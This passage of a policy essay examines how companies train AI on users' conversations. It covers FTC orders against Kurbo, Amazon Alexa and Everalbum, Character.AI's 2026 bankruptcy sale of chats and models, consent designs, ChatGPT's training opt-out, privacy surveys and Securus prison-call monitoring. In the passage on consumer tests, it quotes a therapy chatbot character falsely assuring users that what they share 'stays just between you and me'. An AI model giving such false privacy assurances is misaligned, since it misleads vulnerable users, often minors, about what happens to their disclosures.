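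The Justice Department sued on the FTC's behalf in February 2022, and a court approved the settlement on 3 March, according to the FTC. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million, or at most about $81 for each user known to be under 13. They had to destroy data collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents now agreed to let them keep it. They also had to delete any child's future data within a year of that child's last use of the app.

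The order also required them to destroy any model developed even partly with children's information from the Kurbo programme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the government had not accused Kurbo of training anything, and that nobody had identified such a model. The case therefore shows how far the FTC was prepared to go, but it does not show that a company trained AI on children's food diaries.

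In NutritionInsight's *Weight watching for children* (2022), Kurbo executive Michael Colosi said that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that Kurbo had never sold users' data or targeted children with advertising. That may be true, but COPPA requires a parent's consent whether or not a company sells the data.

### Alexa: children's voices and speech recognition

Amazon trained its voice assistant, Alexa, on children's recordings. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) reported that more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. By default, Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts forever. Amazon said it did so to answer the child's requests, let parents review old recordings and improve speech recognition.

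The government replied that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a question, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping it forever. Amazon's third reason has some merit, because children speak differently from adults and a system trained mostly on adults will make mistakes in recognizing their speech. Better recognition would also help the children who use Alexa, so the training was closely related to the service they were using. In its complaint, the government argued that Amazon could train on children's voices without keeping the recordings indefinitely, not that such training is always unlawful.

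Amazon's handling of deletion was worse. Until mid-2019, Amazon erased only the audio when a parent deleted a child's recording. It kept the transcript, which it could still use to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen along with the "play" button, so the parent would think the audio and transcript had both been deleted. For about a year, some 30,000 employees could also access users' recordings, and roughly half had no business need to.

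Amazon settled although it disagreed with the FTC's claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. Based on the revenue figure in the complaint, the $25 million penalty equals about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue.

The US Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete children's information when parents ask. Amazon must also delete the information linked to a child's profile after 18 months without use, unless a parent wants to keep it. Once Amazon has processed a deletion, it may not use that information to create or improve any "Data Product", which includes models. However, the order expressly lets Amazon keep using any Data Product it created earlier, so a model already trained on a child's recordings can stay in use after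 the recordings are deleted.

### How far each order reached

| | Everalbum (2021) | Kurbo and WW (2022) | Amazon Alexa (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | Broken promises about face recognition and deletion | No proper notice or parental consent; indefinite retention | Indefinite retention; incomplete deletion |
| Was there a known model? | Yes | None identified | Yes |
| Existing models | Destroy | Destroy, if any | Keep |
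| Civil penalty | None | $1.5 million | $25 million |

The Kurbo order required the destruction of any models built with children's data, though there may never have been any. The Alexa order let Amazon keep a model that children's recordings had demonstrably improved. This difference may be partly due to how each company got its data. Kurbo had collected children's information without valid consent from the start. Amazon was accused of keeping recordings too long and ignoring deletion requests, so it had probably held much of its training data lawfully at the time of training. It would have been difficult to separate the effect of that data on the model from the effect of data held unlawfully.

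On the day it announced the Alexa settlement, the FTC also announced one requiring Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC was therefore still using the stronger remedy, and the Alexa terms may reflect what Amazon was willing to sign. The Alexa, Ring, Kurbo and Everalbum cases all settled, so no judge had to decide after a contested hearing whether destroying a model was justified.

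### What counts as a derived model

The words "in whole or in part" clearly cover a model trained or fine-tuned on the data. They probably also cover a model whose developers used the data only to compare versions and choose the best, since that is part of developing it. It is less clear whether they cover a model trained on another model's output. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on children's messages, has it write invented conversations, and trains a new model on those. The company could argue that it built the new model with synthetic text, not with "Personal Information", the term in the Kurbo order.

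The Amazon order would make that argument harder to sustain. Its definition of a Data Product covers derived data, inferences and predictions, as well as services that the data "improved or enhanced". This is the FTC's broadest definition, although the order did the least to existing models. An order that combined this definition with the duty to destroy in the Kurbo order would cover most attempts to evade deletion by passing the data through another model.

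An order to destroy a model may not cover copies held by others. It binds the company, its staff and anyone working in concert with the company who knows of the order. A customer that independently bought a licence a year before the order may be able to keep its copy.

### How a company proves deletion

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and send the FTC a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC also agreed to publish the company's compliance report after a privacy group asked for it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

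In that report, Paravision, formerly Everalbum, says that it submitted its statements on time and that the technology it sells was not trained on data from the Ever app. The public version does not name the destroyed models, describe how the company found them or mention an outside test. The risk of prosecution for a false statement is a serious incentive to be truthful, but an honest manager may not know about a copy on a former colleague's server.

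The report also suggests that the order harmed Paravision less than it might appear. The company had already closed Ever and was training its products on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and purchased images. It had to give up the old models, but could keep the customers, staff and experience it had gained while using them.

Good records of which model used which data make deletion easier to carry out and check. They can also help the government prove the violation, so a careless company might be better off claiming it cannot tell. An order could remove that advantage if it included a presumption that a model used the unlawful data unless the company can show otherwise.

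### One child among millions

Suppose a companion app trains a model on 20 million conversations, including 40 written by an 11-year-old that the company kept after a moderator had recorded her age. Under the wording of the Kurbo order, the company would have to destroy the whole model.

Skadden (2021) asked whether a company should have to delete a model that does not contain the data. A model that has memorised the girl's messages does contain them, so the company should clearly have to delete it. If the model has not memorised them, deleting it protects her very little, though it still denies the company something it gained by breaking the law.

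The number of children wronged hardly affects the cost of destroying a model, because removing one child's data requires the same retraining as removing 100,000 children's. The cost depends on how the company built the model. Retraining may be a modest expense for a fine-tuned model, but for a large model trained from scratch it could be far out of proportion to a violation involving 40 conversations. Approximate unlearning would cost less, but the company would struggle to prove that it had worked.

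A small share of the training data can also be misleading. If a company used 100,000 children's conversations unlawfully, it should not be able to argue that each child's contribution was negligible. Children's recordings were valuable to Amazon because they differed from the adult speech it had in abundance. A better test would measure what the model could do without any of the unlawfully used data.

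### Whether the remedy deters or punishes too much

Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared model deletion with making a dishonest seller give back customers' money. She said a company that breaks the law to get data should lose "the benefits", including the algorithms. Bedoya (2023) made a similar point about the Alexa case in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, writing that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law." Without model deletion, a company could treat a fine as the price of a training set. Everalbum faced no fine, and Amazon's was small for a company of its size.

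Business lawyers have raised reasonable objections. Davis Wright Tremaine criticised the FTC for targeting algorithms in a case that was not about algorithms. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) accepted that the Everalbum order followed from the FTC's view that wrongdoers should forfeit what they gained, but thought the order left important questions unanswered. A company also has little idea how much it might lose from one mistake if an order covers any model developed "in part" with unlawful data.

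Destroying a model can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a therapy app had trained its suicide alert on a few children's messages without valid consent, switching it off at once could leave therapists without warnings for weeks. A court could instead set a deadline for retraining and let the old alert run until then. There would be no comparable reason to keep a sales assistant trained on the same messages, since withdrawing it would at worst lose the company business. The Everalbum and Kurbo orders don't distinguish between these kinds of models, because both depend on how the company obtained the data and not on what the model does.

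The case for destroying a model entirely is therefore strongest where the unlawful data gave the model much of its value, or where retraining is cheap. In other cases, a retraining deadline and a payment equal to the company's gain would remove most of the incentive to use such data, with less damage. State attorneys general have since asked for model deletion in the bankruptcy that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, announced in October 2026.

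### Companion chatbots, toys and teenagers

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect young users. It asked, among other things, how they use or share personal information from conversations. The inquiry is a study and does not accuse the companies of unlawful training.

That month the government also brought a COPPA case against Apitor, which makes programmable robot toys. It alleged that a Chinese company's software in the toys' app had collected children's locations without their parents' consent. The case confirms that COPPA applies to connected toys, but it concerned location data, not conversations.

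State laws fill some of the gap for teenagers. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages. That law does not restrict training. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required certain companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, but this requirement does not let families refuse.

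New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, leaves children under 13 to COPPA but adds protections for users aged 13 to 17. A service may process their personal data only if this is strictly necessary for listed purposes or the teenager gives informed consent. Those purposes include the company's internal operations, but the act doesn't count research and development, or providing products to third parties, as internal operations. A companion app would therefore find it very hard to train an unrelated product on a 15-year-old's identifiable messages without her consent.

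The company must ask for consent separately from any other agreement and make clear that the user can decline. A separate request is much better than a link to the terms of service, but the user may be lonely, attached to the chatbot and eager to please it. New York City's health department said it would address that problem by forbidding Talkspace to request this consent under its Teenspace contract.

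## Character.AI: selling chats and models in bankruptcy

Character.AI, one of the companies in the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It is trying to sell its app, its users' conversations and the models behind its characters. Character.AI is not a health care provider, so HIPAA almost certainly does not cover its users' chats, although it still applies to Talkspace's archive, which also changed owner in 2026. The protection of Character.AI's chats depends on the company's privacy policy, on state and consumer law, and on any conditions the bankruptcy judge attaches to the sale.

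### What the company holds

On Character.AI, people chat with AI characters that they or other users have created. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company has 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on the platform. State attorneys general count more than 21 million accounts in the United States, over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the 21 million figure to company records that Kentucky's attorney general cited in a lawsuit. If both counts are right, millions of the American accounts are probably dormant, and many of their owners may have forgotten what they wrote.

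The states say that some users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters, while other characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each chat comes with the user's profile and IP address. Users the company flagged also have a risk score. The score is meant to help protect suicidal users, but someone else could use it to find vulnerable people.

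These descriptions come from officials who oppose the sale, and no court has confirmed them. But the company's own list of assets for sale includes users' account information and chat content, advertising data, records of consents and age checks, and all its AI models, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

The company also acknowledges that it trains models on users' interactions and that these may contain personal information, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. In a complaint filed on 8 January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the company did not get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, and that it used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model while concealing this.

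The company's general admission makes Kentucky's allegation more plausible but does not show whose chats the company used. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the point. Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for American users under 18. Kentucky is suing partly under its Consumer Data Protection Act, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The act had been in force for a week when the state sued, so a court may have to judge older training under other laws.

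The software itself explicitly told some users that their chats were private. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes tests that it and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund ran on five therapy characters. One character wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A court might give this promise little weight, because a model generated it and nobody at the company chose to make it. But a lonely 15-year-old could have believed it, and would have been more likely to see it than the privacy policy.

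### From the filing to the auction

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It chose to sell its assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which can give a buyer property free of most earlier claims. A court supervises such sales and must hold a hearing, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

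The company divided its assets between two deals. Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, together with certain legal claims. This made Disney a "stalking horse", an opening bidder whose offer others must beat. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models. The states objected to this deal too, but under those terms Disney would not receive anyone's conversations.

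The second deal covers the platform, including the accounts and chats. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The company's template contract of 5 November included none of the nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

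Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI named it the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities, without disclosing who owned the company. The judge accepted the bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal its backer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Users had good reason to want this information, since it is hard to guess what a buyer might do with their conversations without knowing what else it owns.

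At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash. With other consideration, the bid came to more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings will be entitled to buy the platform if the winning deal fails.

Neither deal was final by 6 December 2026. The court had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

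### When a court can override a privacy promise

American law on this question grew out of the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop, in 2000. Toysmart had told customers it would never share their information with a third party, and then put its customer list up for sale. The list included family profiles with children's names and birthdays. The FTC sued, but agreed to a sale if the list went with the whole website to a buyer in a related market that would keep Toysmart's promises. Dozens of states thought even that sale would break the promise, and the judge declined to approve the conditions before a buyer had appeared. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

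In 2005 Congress added a rule to section 363. It applies when a company has told people that it will not transfer their personal information to outsiders, and that policy is in force on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information only if one of two conditions holds:

- the sale is consistent with the policy; or
- the court approves the sale after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, having considered the circumstances and found no showing that the sale would violate other laws.

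A privacy promise can therefore delay a sale and add scrutiny, but it does not give users a veto.

Character.AI and its critics disagree about whether the company made such a promise. The states quote its privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The policy also permits the company to transfer personal information if somebody buys the business. Character.AI argues that this provision allows the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

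The company's reading of the current wording is reasonable. A business can refrain from selling customer data day to day and still reserve the right to transfer its records when the whole business is sold. The timing is more troubling. Smalley reported that Character.AI updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. The bankruptcy rule depends on the policy in force on the filing date, so a company in trouble could improve its position by rewriting its policy a few months before it files.

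The Trustee therefore asked the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes. The request does not prove the transfer clause was new. If it was, someone who stopped using the app in 2024 would never have agreed to it, and consumer law might still protect them. The FTC has long objected to companies that apply a materially changed policy to old data without asking users.

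The 2005 rule also suits conversations poorly. It defines personal information mainly through contact details such as names, postal addresses and email addresses, the details a toy shop's customer list contained. A seller could argue that the rule doesn't cover a chat without those details, even if what the user wrote would identify them. That argument is much weaker here because the buyer would get the accounts along with the chats.

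### What the privacy ombudsman can do

A consumer privacy ombudsman advises the judge but cannot block a sale. Under the bankruptcy code, the advice can cover the company's privacy policy, what consumers would gain or lose, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The Trustee wanted the ombudsman to look especially closely at minors' data, health information and anything users would reasonably expect to stay private.

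On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee named Lucy Thomson on 18 November. Thomson must identify privacy problems and propose protections before the company can sell any assets, according to the North Carolina attorney general's account in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). These could include leaving some records out of the sale or asking users to opt in to the transfer.

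This is more outside scrutiny than Crisis Text Line's conversations received before the charity licensed them to Loris. Thomson is independent of the seller and can address a judge who has the power to refuse the sale. But the appointment came 13 days before the auction and 19 days before the hearing, leaving very little time to examine 21 million accounts and the history of several models. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Thomson and the Trustee withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder once they knew its backer. That settled who could open the bidding, but not whether the sale itself protects users.

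The bankruptcy of 23andMe, which held the genetic data of about 15 million customers, is the closest recent precedent. The company filed in March 2025, and an ombudsman reviewed the sale. In June, states opposed the sale in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), which the North Carolina Department of Justice published. Later that month, the judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, although a few states still objected.

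The 23andMe case helps Character.AI in one respect, since it shows that a court may let very sensitive records pass to a new owner that will continue the service. However, Wojcicki's nonprofit had committed to honouring the existing privacy policy and letting customers delete their data, while Smirks and Pangs made no comparable commitment in the contract it signed in November.

### What the buyer could do with the chats

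In that contract, Character.AI made statements to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but those statements lapse when the sale closes. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for after the sale. The contract also requires a court order that lets the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", shields the buyer from claims over earlier chats, and imposes no obligations that the buyer has not accepted.

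Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the deal on these terms. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield warned that the new owner could use the conversations however it liked and even resell them (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The states also say the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

This seems a fair account of the contract, but it is probably too strong as an account of the buyer's legal position. Many states give residents a right to have their data deleted, and a new owner large enough to fall under those laws would have to comply even if its contract left out that requirement. The states argue that privacy laws still apply in bankruptcy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Smalley that the buyer would be bound by the old privacy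 policy, though it could offer users incentives to accept a new one.

The judge could remove much of this uncertainty by writing the existing privacy promises into the order that approves the sale. Smirks and Pangs might then withdraw, because its contract allows only obligations it has accepted. That threat is less serious than in November, when Smirks and Pangs was the only known bidder. Faisal reports that Immersive Holdings offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration, so the creditors would not lose everything if the winning bidder withdrew.

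Character.AI says the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs will run the platform, and the records must move with it so that people can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. The rest of the deal supports this explanation. The buyer is also taking the brand, the apps and 58 contracts for servers and other AI infrastructure, which would be useless to a firm that wanted only the transcripts. Closing the platform would also hurt users who are attached to a character they have talked to for years. Using the records to continue the same service for the same people is closely related to their original use, and would probably satisfy even the European compatibility test.

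However, the buyer's current intention to continue the service does not bind it. At the reported rate, three months of losses would about equal the cash price. Smirks and Pangs may cut costs, but it will have a strong reason to look for new income. It could train a customer-service product on the chats, or license them to another company that wants examples of emotional conversation. Smirks and Pangs could also be sold, and the new owner would not have made even the assurances that Smirks and Pangs has given.

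There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs or Octave plans any of this. Unrelated reuse is a danger because nothing restricts it and there is a market for such records. Smalley reported that Google had offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted to use to train models. Google would buy the data without taking over the airline, and the employees had supplied that data to do their jobs.

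### Minors' accounts and the models that remain

When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" would go to the buyer. This meets much of the states' objection. If the company carries it out fully, the new owner will not receive children's conversations from more than two million accounts.

To exclude children's chats from a sale, the company has to know which users are children. Kentucky complained in January that the limits on open-ended chats applied only to users who reported being under 18. If the company sorts accounts by the same self-reported ages, it will transfer the chats of a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19. Its age checks may identify some of these users, but no outsider has published a test of how many.

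The wording also may not cover users who have since turned 18. Someone who was 15 in 2023 is an adult by the end of 2026 and may no longer count as an "under-18 user", even though the account contains three years of teenage conversations. The company could exclude messages based on the user's age when they wrote them, but it did not promise that in its announcement. It also did not explain what would happen to the excluded records, which the bankrupt company would still hold. Deleting them quickly would protect the children but could destroy evidence that families or states need for their lawsuits.

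The sale also includes the models, which are a harder problem. Withholding a child's chats from the buyer does not change a model that has already learned from them, just as deleting a training log would not. If Kentucky is right, Smirks and Pangs would benefit commercially from children's disclosures even without receiving any account labelled as a child's. The models might also have memorised some passages, though nobody has publicly shown that they can reproduce a minor's messages.

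The states have asked the judge to exclude both certain sensitive data and the models trained on them from the sale, citing the FTC's orders against Kurbo and Everalbum. Those orders are weaker precedents than they seem because both companies agreed to them after the government accused them of breaking specific laws, while the bankruptcy court has not decided whether Character.AI trained on anything unlawfully. Excluding every model could also leave the buyer with an app that cannot respond to users, and would reduce the money available to creditors.

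A narrower order might be enough. According to the states' filings, as Jones describes them, Character.AI told the buyer it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records exist and are reliable, Thomson could ask which models used conversations from under-18 accounts. The judge could then exclude those models, or let the app keep running on condition that the buyer replaces them by a fixed date. Replacing some of them may be fairly cheap, because the company said in 2024 that it would make more use of other developers' models, and it could fine-tune such a model again without the children's chats.

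Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language models in 2024, two years before the bankruptcy, so even a complete exclusion would not cover any copies Google may hold. The public terms of the licence do not show whether those models were trained on minors' conversations.

Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. A long pause could defeat that purpose. The company loses about a third of the winning cash bid each month, and if it runs out of money, it may have nobody left to answer questions about its training data. A two-week pause would cost roughly $4 million at that rate, which is a substantial sum for the creditors. But the records will be much easier to examine before the sale closes, while Character.AI still needs the judge's approval and its statements to the buyer about consent and minors are still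 in force.

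## Forms of consent that could limit reuse

Smirks and Pangs wanted a court order letting it take over Character.AI's chats without asking users again. Services that do ask can give users anything from real control to almost none, depending on when they ask and how they treat users who never answer.

### Five designs and a ban

The table compares five ways a service could get consent to train a model on its users' conversations.

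| Design | What the person sees | When | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent bundled into terms | A link to terms they must accept | Before they can use the service | They go without the service |
| Opt-out | A switch in the settings, already on | Whenever they look for it | The service can use their conversations |
| Separate opt-in | A yes-or-no question about training | At sign-up or later, apart from the terms | The service leaves their conversations out |
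| Broad consent with a review committee | A description of the kinds of future use and of who will review them | Once | The service leaves their conversations out |
| Dynamic consent | A message about one proposed use | Before each new use | That use goes ahead without their conversations |

Crisis Text Line used the first design. Opt-out and opt-in can use the same setting and differ only in its default. The default matters most to people who are unlikely to change it, such as someone in the middle of a panic attack. An opt-in also has to let people refuse and keep using the service. Otherwise it is still bundled consent, even if it asks for a separate click.

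Broad consent suits people who are willing to help but don't want to study every project. After they agree, their protection depends on the committee, which needs the power to review every proposed use, including commercial ones, and to reject any of them. Crisis Text Line's committee had no such power over the Loris licence.

Dynamic consent gives people the most control, but to reach them, the operator must keep a link between each conversation and a phone number that it might otherwise delete to protect the person. An abusive partner who reads the person's phone could also see a message asking about "your conversation in March". Li, Xiao and Li (2026) note in *Disclose with Care* that balancing privacy with ease of use is often difficult in designs of this kind. Someone who gets a request every month may start accepting them without reading them.

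A ban on reuse takes the decision away from the user. It can cover a type of data, such as children's crisis messages, or a purpose, such as advertising. New York City chose this approach for Teenspace.

### How ChatGPT's opt-out works

OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting without losing their chat history. Voice mode has a separate control. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety.

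By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from ChatGPT's business, education or healthcare versions. If a hospital worker types a patient's symptoms into the hospital's account, that conversation is therefore excluded automatically, but a patient who types the same symptoms at home has to find the setting that opts out of training.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out covers only new conversations. If someone writes about a breakdown in March and opts out in May, the opt-out does not cover the March conversation. A user who has opted out can also unintentionally allow OpenAI to train on an entire conversation by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply.

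A parent or guardian with a linked account may be able to control whether a teenager's conversations are used for training. OpenAI's help pages do not describe a different default for teenagers, so a 15-year-old whose account is not linked apparently starts with training switched on.

OpenAI's rules for health conversations changed during 2026. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated space for health questions. OpenAI promised at the time that "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models." In July, the company opened the feature to American adults.

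By 19 November, OpenAI had narrowed the promise. Its *Health Privacy Notice* still rules out training on medical records that users connect to ChatGPT, but allows training on conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. So unless a user has switched training off, OpenAI could train on ChatGPT's explanation of their connected psychiatric record, though not on the record itself.

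OpenAI says this helps make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which is a closely related use. But ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and OpenAI also says that users' conversations improve its models' general capabilities. Other companies build products on those models, so a conversation about depression could in principle contribute slightly to a shop's customer-service software without OpenAI sharing the text.

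The United States has no general privacy law, so companies make most of these choices themselves, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios (*OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026). A user who relied on OpenAI's January promise would have to see the later notice to learn that the promise no longer covered every health conversation.

### What people say they accept

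Researchers often study such expectations with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Any transfer has five features: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions attached, such as confidentiality or consent (the "transmission principle").

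When a woman texts a crisis counsellor about self-harm, she expects the counsellor to keep it confidential. If the helpline passes her message to a software firm, the information stays the same but the recipient and conditions change. The theory can explain why she might feel wronged even though she sent the message willingly and nobody else has recognised her.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which of these features matter to people. They surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT and showed each of them 30 short scenarios about the sharing of their own conversations. A computer randomly varied seven details:

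- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company;
- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China;
- the purpose, such as training AI, assessing mental health or personalising advertising;
- which conversations the recipient got, such as those about health or relationships;
- whether the user was asked for consent in advance, only informed, or not told;
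- whether the conversations were anonymised;
- whether identifying details were removed.

Participants made 9,000 ratings of how appropriate a use was and 9,000 of how much it would concern them. The average was 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

Only the last three details had a detectable effect. Telling users nothing lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Keeping identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. It made no clear difference whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurer, or whether the purpose was assessing mental health or personalising advertising.

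The researchers conclude that people care most about safeguards such as consent, but the effects are small. All three safeguards together add about 7.5 points, so most of the disapproval remains even when all of them are in place. A scenario with all three safeguards and a hospital as the recipient still scored only about 41.

The study also provides little evidence for choosing opt-in over simple notice. Users who were informed rated the sharing only 0.4 points lower than those who were asked, a difference that could easily be chance. The scenarios said the user had been asked for consent but not how the user had answered, which may have weakened the effect.

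Purpose may still matter to people. Those who have to judge 30 scenarios with seven changing details may look for familiar words such as "anonymized" and skim the rest. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious analysis is more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones. In another part of the survey, they asked directly about particular uses of chat history. Willingness averaged 63 out of 100 for getting more personalised answers, 47 for improving product recommendations and 27 for making the user's social media posts more popular. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but people seemed to distinguish between purposes when they considered them one at a time.

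About 27% of participants had used ChatGPT for mental health support. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 such users. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and 17 had only a vague idea of how a company might store or use what they wrote. Many were worried, but none wanted to stop using the chatbot.

The researchers call this an "emergency privacy trade-off", in which the need for relief outweighs a distant risk. One participant described asking herself, "How can I help myself right now?" That is a reasonable choice for someone who cannot afford a therapist, but it is little evidence of whether she would want her words used in another product. Nine participants wanted the chatbot to detect mental health conversations and offer a privacy prompt or a temporary mode. People would then not have to find a setting while distressed, but the software would have to analyse what they wrote to detect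 when to offer these options.

A service can also let people review a conversation after they have calmed down. In an experiment by Li, Xiao and Li, a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit their answers afterwards, another could edit freely, and a third also got AI suggestions for removing or generalising identifying details. The suggestions reduced the identifying information without significantly lowering the quality of the interviews. Free editing sometimes led people to add new details.

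All three groups felt about equally in control, even though the group with suggestions protected itself better. Asking users whether they feel in control therefore can't show that a company's consent process works. The interviews were also much less personal than a crisis conversation, where removing the details might remove the story.

The surveys and interviews with ChatGPT users covered only adults, and neither measured how many people would agree if a service actually asked to train on their chats. Even the general public often misunderstands privacy policies. Kwesi and colleagues cite surveys in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. A high rate of agreement may therefore reflect misplaced trust.

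### Securus and prisoners' calls

Prisoners have even less freedom to refuse than most people in a crisis. In 2023, Securus Technologies, which provides phone and video calls in American prisons and jails, began building AI tools from its archive of recorded calls. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* describes a model the company developed from seven years of calls in Texas prisons. Securus also spent about a year testing a broader model at locations it would not name. Its president, Kevin Elder, has publicly acknowledged the training.

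The software looks for signs of planned crimes in calls, texts and emails, and flags them for a person to review. In a sponsored article, *The Unexpected Frontier for AI*, Securus executives Elder and Matthew (2025) argue that the software can warn officers about conflicts before they turn violent. They also say that automation frees officers in understaffed prisons to spend more time with prisoners, and that people should still make the decisions.

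This is a serious argument, and prisoners could benefit too. A man threatened by a gang might be glad that an officer got a warning. Securus says it has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* reports that the company gave no specific examples of how AI contributed.

Both people on a prisoner's call hear that Securus is recording it. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, called this "coercive consent" in comments to MIT Technology Review, Futurism reported. A prisoner who objects may have no other practical way to speak to his children. Tylek also points out that Securus charges prisoners for the calls and doesn't pay them for the data it collects.

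Families may also pay for the software. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to raise its planned limits on call prices by as much as 83%. In state prisons, for example, the planned limit rose from 6 to 11 cents a minute. The new policy lets companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring calls. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said in June that its actions could lead to wider use of "beneficial public safety tools", including advanced AI.

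Whether the Securus model counts as an unrelated product depends on whether we consider the company's purpose or the prisoner's. Securus recorded the calls for security and built a security tool, so the two uses seem closely related from the company's side. But the prisoner was calling to ask about his daughter's exam, and the tool serves the prison that holds him. Prisoners and their families face a sharper conflict of interest than the one between a texter and a customer-service company.

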